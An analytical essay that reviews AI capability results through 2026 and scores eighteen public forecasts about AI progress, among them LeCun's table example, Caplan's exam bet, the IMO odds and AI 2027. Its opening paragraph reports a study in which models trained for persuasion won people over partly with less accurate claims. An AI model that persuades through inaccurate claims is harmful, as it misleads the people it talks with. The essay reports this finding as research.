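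No program can check whether an argument will persuade someone, so the result counts against a strict narrow-gains claim. But it may reflect speed more than insight. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, and that training for persuasion could raise the effect by as much as 51 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuasion is a poor test of whether a model knows more than people, because false claims can win and a debater who had to check every claim would be at a disadvantage.

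### Where models still fell short

Some of the weakest results of 2026 came from ordinary computer work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether models can carry out tasks by operating a computer as an office worker would. In June 2026 the full-completion rate was 20.6 percent. OpenAI later reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores aren't comparable with the earlier one, which counts only tasks finished completely. For example, if each task has ten independent parts and a model gets each part right 85 percent of the time, it scores 85 percent with partial credit but completes only about 20 percent of tasks. Astra improved on Sol by OpenAI's measure, but that doesn't show how often someone could leave a whole task to Astra.

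Models were also weak at learning on the job. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. Epoch concluded that they struggle to. The finding is closer to Sutton and Sutskever's complaint that models stop learning after training and generalise poorly from what they experience. A lack of ways to check the models' work does not explain it, because a game has clear rules and results.

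Research requires both long tasks and judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two projects is a very small sample, and the researchers judging the results might prefer their own approach to a question. Still, they knew the problems well, and the agents succeeded at the parts a program could test but failed at choosing what was worth showing.

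In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. By then, OpenAI's models had also produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for about 90 years.

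## The forecasts scored

People predicted many of these results in advance, and some bet money on them. Someone who knows what happened can easily score a forecast unfairly by picking the reading that makes it look foolish or wise, so the scoring rules come first.

### Scoring rules

This section covers only dated public statements that some result could contradict. Each entry records the forecast, the version of the objection it concerns, the human standard used for comparison, and the deadline. If the forecaster named no standard, the forecast is scored against both the typical professional and the best specialist, and it counts as partly true if it holds against only one.

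A forecast is false if a result has contradicted it or its deadline has passed without the predicted event. It is true if the deadline has passed and the forecast held. It is partly true if only some of it held, and still open if there isn't enough evidence yet to judge it. It is too vague if people could reasonably disagree about whether a result contradicts it. A probability below 50 percent counts as a forecast that the event won't happen. All verdicts are as of early December 2026.

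These rules don't treat the two sides equally. A forecast that a model will never do something can be scored false but not true, because there is always more time, whereas a forecast with a date can be scored true or false. Sceptics in this debate mostly said "never" and optimists mostly gave dates, so a shortage of true verdicts for sceptics is not evidence against them.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. People are more likely to repeat a forecast that failed in an amusing way than a dull one that came true. If half of all forecasts fail, and people repeat failures five times as often as successes, five-sixths of the forecasts in circulation will be failures. The table below draws on forecasts that people still discuss, so it can show how particular claims did, but not how often either side was right.

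### Eighteen forecasts

About half of these forecasts come from earlier sections, and the rest are new. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *AI Bet*, bet that AI would not do well on his exams. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on ten harder tasks. Two sceptics, Thane Ruthenis in *A Bear Case* and Lunt in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, published long lists of predictions in 2025. On the optimistic side, *2025 in AI predictions* grades a remark by Elon Musk, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast by Anthropic. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman that year.

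| Forecaster | Forecast | Claim at issue | Yardstick | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020 | Models will first match people at predicting text between 2027 and 2038 | None (speed) | Human readers | 2038 | False |
| Byrnes, 2020 | A transformer can't get more than a couple of steps beyond common concepts | Missing-knowledge | Widely shared concepts | None | Too vague |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Subhuman | Any person | None | False |
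| Christiano, early 2022 | AI won't win Olympiad gold (under 8 percent) | None (speed) | Gold medallists | 2025 contest | False |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get an A on five of six exams | Subhuman | Good undergraduates | January 2029 | Still open |
| Model collapse preprint, 2023 | Training on model output causes irreversible defects | Recycling | Earlier models | None | Partly true |
| Cotton-Barratt, December 2023 | Progress will slow near the best human level in skills learned by emulation | Imitation-only | Best specialist | None | Still open |
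| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | None (speed) | Every individual | End of 2025 | False |
| Heninger, 2024 | Neural networks won't make any of six inventions | Missing-knowledge | Great inventors | 2050 | Still open |
| Marcus, November 2024 | Scaling has reached diminishing returns | Subhuman | Earlier models | None | Partly true |
| Marcus, in the bet with Brundage | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | Subhuman | From ordinary readers to Nobel laureates | End of 2027 | Still open |
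| Marcus, 2025 | No single system will manage more than four of them | Subhuman | The same | End of 2025 | True |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | RL won't generalise meaningfully beyond easily checked work | Narrow-gains | None stated | None | Partly true |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI will arrive | None (speed) | Nobel laureates in most fields | Early 2027 | Still open |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | AI will surpass the best programmers, then everyone | None (speed) | Best specialists | End of 2027 | Still open |
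| Lunt, 2025 | People will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Subhuman | General opinion | End of 2027 | Still open |
| LessWrong commenter, 2025 | Models that predict people will plateau near human level | Training-target | None stated | None | Too vague |
| Cropley, November 2025 | No language model can be more creative than an average person | Training-target | Average person | None | False |

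Of the five false forecasts, only Musk's overestimated progress. Gwern was an optimist, but the date he estimated was too late, because GPT-3 already predicted text better than people did when he made the estimate. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026 met Cropley's two tests of creativity, novelty and effectiveness, and no average person could have produced it.

### The object on the table

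In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too. LeCun thought that no text anywhere explained this, so a language model would never learn it, not even a far-future "GPT-5000". He also said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that only a year later, GPT-4 could easily reason about such things. Even if LeCun was right that few writers state the rule, people write about waiters carrying trays, drinks spilling on trains and removal men forgetting to empty a cupboard, and a model that has learned the rule predicts those passages better.

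The failure doesn't settle LeCun's wider claim, because a model can answer a question about a table without being able to control a robot that carries one. In a later interview, quoted by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he said models are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that require common sense and planning. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, quotes a narrower claim, that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Leading models now also train on images and through reinforcement learning, so even a model that everyone agreed was at human level would not refute that narrower claim.

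### Caplan's exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 exam in labour economics, and it earned a D. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterm exams by 30 January 2029. Barnett chooses the AI, which gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. Caplan bet against AI because he thought at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

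OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months later. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected that his blog post had entered the training data, so he gave it a new exam. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

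Two A's don't win the bet. If a model has an 80 percent chance of an A on each exam, independently, it gets at least five out of six with probability

$$6(0.8)^5(0.2)+(0.8)^6\approx 0.66$$

At 95 percent per exam, the figure is 97 percent. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett also marked the first exam himself. He gave it an A, but not by a huge margin, and he wasn't sure that GPT-4 could win. Models have improved so much since then that Caplan's position looks very weak.

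Results depend heavily on the choice of examiner, though. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes a test with questions from recent final exams in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90. Judged by that exam, the sceptics would have seemed to be winning in 2023.

### The Olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and in late 2021 they looked for a near-term event to which they gave different odds. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025, at less than 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. Both numbers are low, but the purpose was to see who had given the outcome more probability, so the forecasts shouldn't be scored simply as right or wrong.

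Christiano proposed to measure this in bits. Taking the forecasts as exactly 8 and 16 percent, Yudkowsky would gain the first amount if an AI won gold, and Christiano the second if none did:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit}\qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\text{ bits}$$

The gain is larger for gold because the more surprising outcome is stronger evidence of who had the better model of the world. Some commenters objected that a full bit, which would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, was too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

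In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level IMO score, and *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that the system had no tools or internet access. An online betting market on the question settled in favour of an AI gold, and Christiano confirmed that the settlement was correct. He had written in advance that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

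He did better on a second forecast. He gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions, and both gold-level systems failed to solve the sixth problem in 2025. A commenter who had won a silver medal in 2016 had written that in some years an AI might score 35 points on the five easier problems without being remotely able to solve the last. Both systems scored exactly 35. However, the commenter was thinking of programs with special methods for geometry and algebra, and OpenAI said its system was general.

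Christiano's odds concerned the speed of progress and not a ceiling, since he expected language models to surpass people eventually.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage agreed on the terms of their bet soon after Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 20/22, or about 91 percent, chance of winning to break even. In an early 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

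The tasks vary enormously in difficulty. Four of them are following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The other six are:

- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- reliably writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for people who aren't programmers;
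- translating arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check;
- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms;
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on the same terms.

*2025 in AI predictions* also records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He was right, because no system had convincingly done any of the six harder tasks by then.

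The main bet is closer than it looked in early 2025. The formal proofs of 2026 make it plausible that AI will complete the mathematical task, and judges might accept the Navier–Stokes proof as a great discovery. But Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, and those two could be the prize-winning books and screenplays. If Marcus wins for that reason, it will mean that AI has not matched the best novelists and screenwriters, but models could still be better than most professionals at most things.

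### Predictions of a plateau

Lunt also wrote in response to AI 2027. Besides a plateau, Lunt expected that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and would make no important scientific breakthrough except by accident. The claim about breakthroughs has already failed, since OpenAI deliberately set its model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Lunt could reply that the resulting proof taught mathematicians too little to count as an important breakthrough. Another forecast, that AI would be able to beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before, was fairly optimistic.

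Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step reasoning, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. Lunt expects a plateau because he or she considers language models good only at shallow thinking. One of Lunt's arguments resembles Byrnes's point about layers. The Collatz process halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, the process takes 111 steps to reach 1, so a network with 96 layers can't work through it in a single pass.

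A model can write the steps down, but Lunt considers this a poor substitute. Lunt compares the model to a person who has ten seconds to think, writes one word, and then forgets everything about the problem except the words written so far. This exaggerates the limitation, because when a transformer produces a new token, each layer can use what the layer below it computed for all the earlier tokens, so much of the intermediate work is kept. However, a late layer can't send a result back to an early one except through the token the model writes.

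A commenter objected that the length of task models could complete had been doubling faster and faster, and that people had repeatedly predicted a plateau since GPT-2. Lunt answered that benchmarks measure shallow thinking, and that the only way Lunt knew to measure deep thinking was personal judgement. No test score can refute this argument. But the forecast about general opinion could still prove wrong, which makes it more useful than the theory behind it.

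Ruthenis's forecast gave him similar grounds to dispute a miss. He predicted that GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 gained about 12 points over GPT-4.5, which had gained about 11 over GPT-4. But he had also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", so he could reject an index made of benchmarks. His prediction also assumed that GPT-5 would be a much larger base model, and he already suspected that OpenAI would use the name for something else.

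The evidence on his central forecast, about RL, is mixed. Gains from mathematics have spread to some other subjects, and models have written proofs that no simple program can check, but models are still bad at judging what research is worth presenting. He expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to prove misleading or cherry-picked, but that no longer holds for mathematics. Unusually for a sceptic, he was too optimistic about one benchmark. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but they did not beat its hardest tier until September 2026. He had warned that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold.

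The table omits some well-known articles from this period because they raise questions instead of making forecasts. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Newport suggested in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that current AI might be about as good as it would get for a while. He argued that companies had turned to refining their models after pre-training because scaling had stopped producing large leaps. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) said that language models "may be nearing their limits". Read as forecasts, both articles would have implied slower progress. The best score on Epoch's index instead rose at a faster rate, gaining 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, compared with 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though the index doesn't measure how useful those gains were.

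Marcus's 2024 claim of diminishing returns is partly true. Returns diminish when measured by loss, but the slowdown many readers expected from this did not occur, even among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning.

The LessWrong comment in the table is the purest recent statement of the imitation objection. The commenter expected models that predict what a person would say to know more than any human, but to be not far above people in intelligence and perhaps below them in creativity. When told that predicting people can require more ability than those people have, the commenter compared the problem to predicting an undiscovered alien species, and argued that a model could predict the aliens' next word only if they thought much as people do. The argument has force against Sutskever's idea of asking a model what an exceptionally wise person would do. But the forecast includes no measure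 for "not far above" and no date for "eventually". The commenter admitted that events might soon prove it wrong.

### Six inventions by 2050

Heninger made his predictions in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* while admitting that similar ones by other people had failed. Besides inventing cubism from photographs and quantum mechanics from classical physics, he would be surprised if AI managed any of these:

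- a language model trained on a single language inventing a new one;
- a program that labels images inventing grammar;
- an image model that has never seen text inventing writing;
- a model trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry inventing hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point.

Each forecast restricts the model's training data. This makes the test fair, but it may never be run, because developers want to train models on as much data as possible, and a model trained on text about cubism doesn't qualify. Even if GPT-6 Astra founded a new branch of physics, that would not refute any of Heninger's six predictions.

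The geometry prediction is the easiest to test, but someone would first have to decide what counts as success. A program whose checker accepts only Euclid's axioms can't be rewarded for dropping one, but if the designers let it change the axioms, they have already supplied the most important idea. The first prediction has a similar difficulty, since an English-only training set would have to exclude foreign words and perhaps also every English description of foreign grammar.

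### Model collapse as a forecast

People often cite the 2023 model-collapse preprint as a prediction that AI-written web pages would stop progress. Its abstract claims only that training on model output causes irreversible defects. This is true of a chain of models that learn only from one another's unchecked output, but not in general.

The popular version of the model collapse forecast has been less accurate. The best models have scored higher every year since 2023, while the share of machine-written text online grew, and DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on some of that text. Collapse may still have made models worse in ways these scores don't measure, such as fluency in languages with little text online.

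### The early dates

*2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast as mostly false, but notes that models' uneven abilities make it hard to assess. It also records two more specific forecasts that failed. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of that year, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Both were wrong about when these abilities would arrive and who would get there. But OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof nine months after the deadline, and by then models from several companies were writing long formal proofs.

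The deadline for Anthropic's forecast is a few months away. Redwood Research put the probability that it would come true at about 6 percent, under a more precise definition of powerful AI, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The models of late 2026 can prove theorems that no one had been able to prove, but they still often fail at ordinary research and office tasks, so they don't meet a standard that covers most fields.

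The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. One of the closest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model had reached 82 percent by the end of September. OpenAI later found flawed tests in many of the problems, so the last few percentage points may not mean much.

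In the scenario, superhuman programmers arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, they would arrive after about 35 months (23/0.65), in March 2028. This calculation assumes that every part of the scenario slips equally, but some parts have slipped more than others. By the project's estimates, AI companies' revenue reached about 80 percent of the predicted level, but the boost that AI gave to AI research, on which the later stages mostly depend, was only 17 percent of the predicted amount.

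Lunt identified the same weak point before the grading. The scenario's background research assumes that one step would take human researchers 19 years and that AI would make the work 25 times faster, so the step takes about nine months. If AI makes the work only 2.5 times faster, the step takes 7.6 years. Lunt rightly complained that such numbers are guesses, however much calculation accompanies them, but readily admitted relying on intuition for forecasts too.

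Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* for getting nearly everything right. He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Selection bias also affects this record, since a forecaster whose 2021 predictions had turned out badly would have attracted less attention in 2025.

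Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, so its main claim is still open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fall behind.

Surveys of larger groups avoid some of this bias, but their results differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a different set of forecasts had overshot, and that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 had predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two findings are compatible because they concern different forecasters and periods,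 and neither is evidence that all forecasters err in the same direction.

### Verdicts on the versions

**The training-target claim is false.** Researchers tested it directly while next-token prediction was still the main way to improve a model. By 2022 even small models predicted text better than people, and larger ones kept improving, so training still rewarded improvement beyond human level. Chess models also outplayed the people they had learned from, which refutes the claim for a task other than prediction. Neither result shows that a predictor becomes superhuman at work people value.

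**The missing-knowledge claim is false in its broad form for what people could deduce, but its exact form is untested.** Models have proved new theorems, so they can add to human knowledge. But those models had also learned from RL, and most had a proof checker to correct them. No one has shown a comparable result from a model that had only human text to work from. For facts that nobody can deduce, such as the side effects of a new drug, the claim is surely correct, but only for a learner that can't run experiments.

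**The recycling claim is true of unselected output but false in general.** Researchers have tested this version of the objection most directly, both in the collapse experiments and by training models on output that an outside check had selected.

**The imitation-only claim was never properly tested.** No model trained only by imitation has surpassed the best people across many fields, so nothing has refuted it. But developers were already adding training on human ratings by 2022, and from late 2024 the leading models also depended on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The plateau that Cotton-Barratt expected had less than a year to appear before the training method changed. The exam results of GPT-4's base model and the literary passages by fine-tuned models suggest that imitation reaches at least a professional standard in some work, but it is unknown whether it would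 have stopped there.

**The narrow-gains claim is still open, though its strict form has failed.** RL on mathematics also improved models at other subjects. A clean refutation would need a model that had practised only on checkable problems and then surpassed the best people at work without such checks. The persuasion results come close, but models can be trained directly in persuasion, and speed may explain much of the models' advantage. Results in forecasting, research judgement and long office tasks have so far given the claim some support.

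**The claim that language models would stay below human level has proved false for many kinds of work but remains open for the full range.** Models have outperformed capable people on exams, in contests and at short professional tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. It also reports that the economic effects remained muted, so matching experts on well-specified tasks is evidently different from doing their jobs. Those who said that language models would never come close to human ability were wrong, unless they meant models trained on text alone, which the leading developers no longer build.
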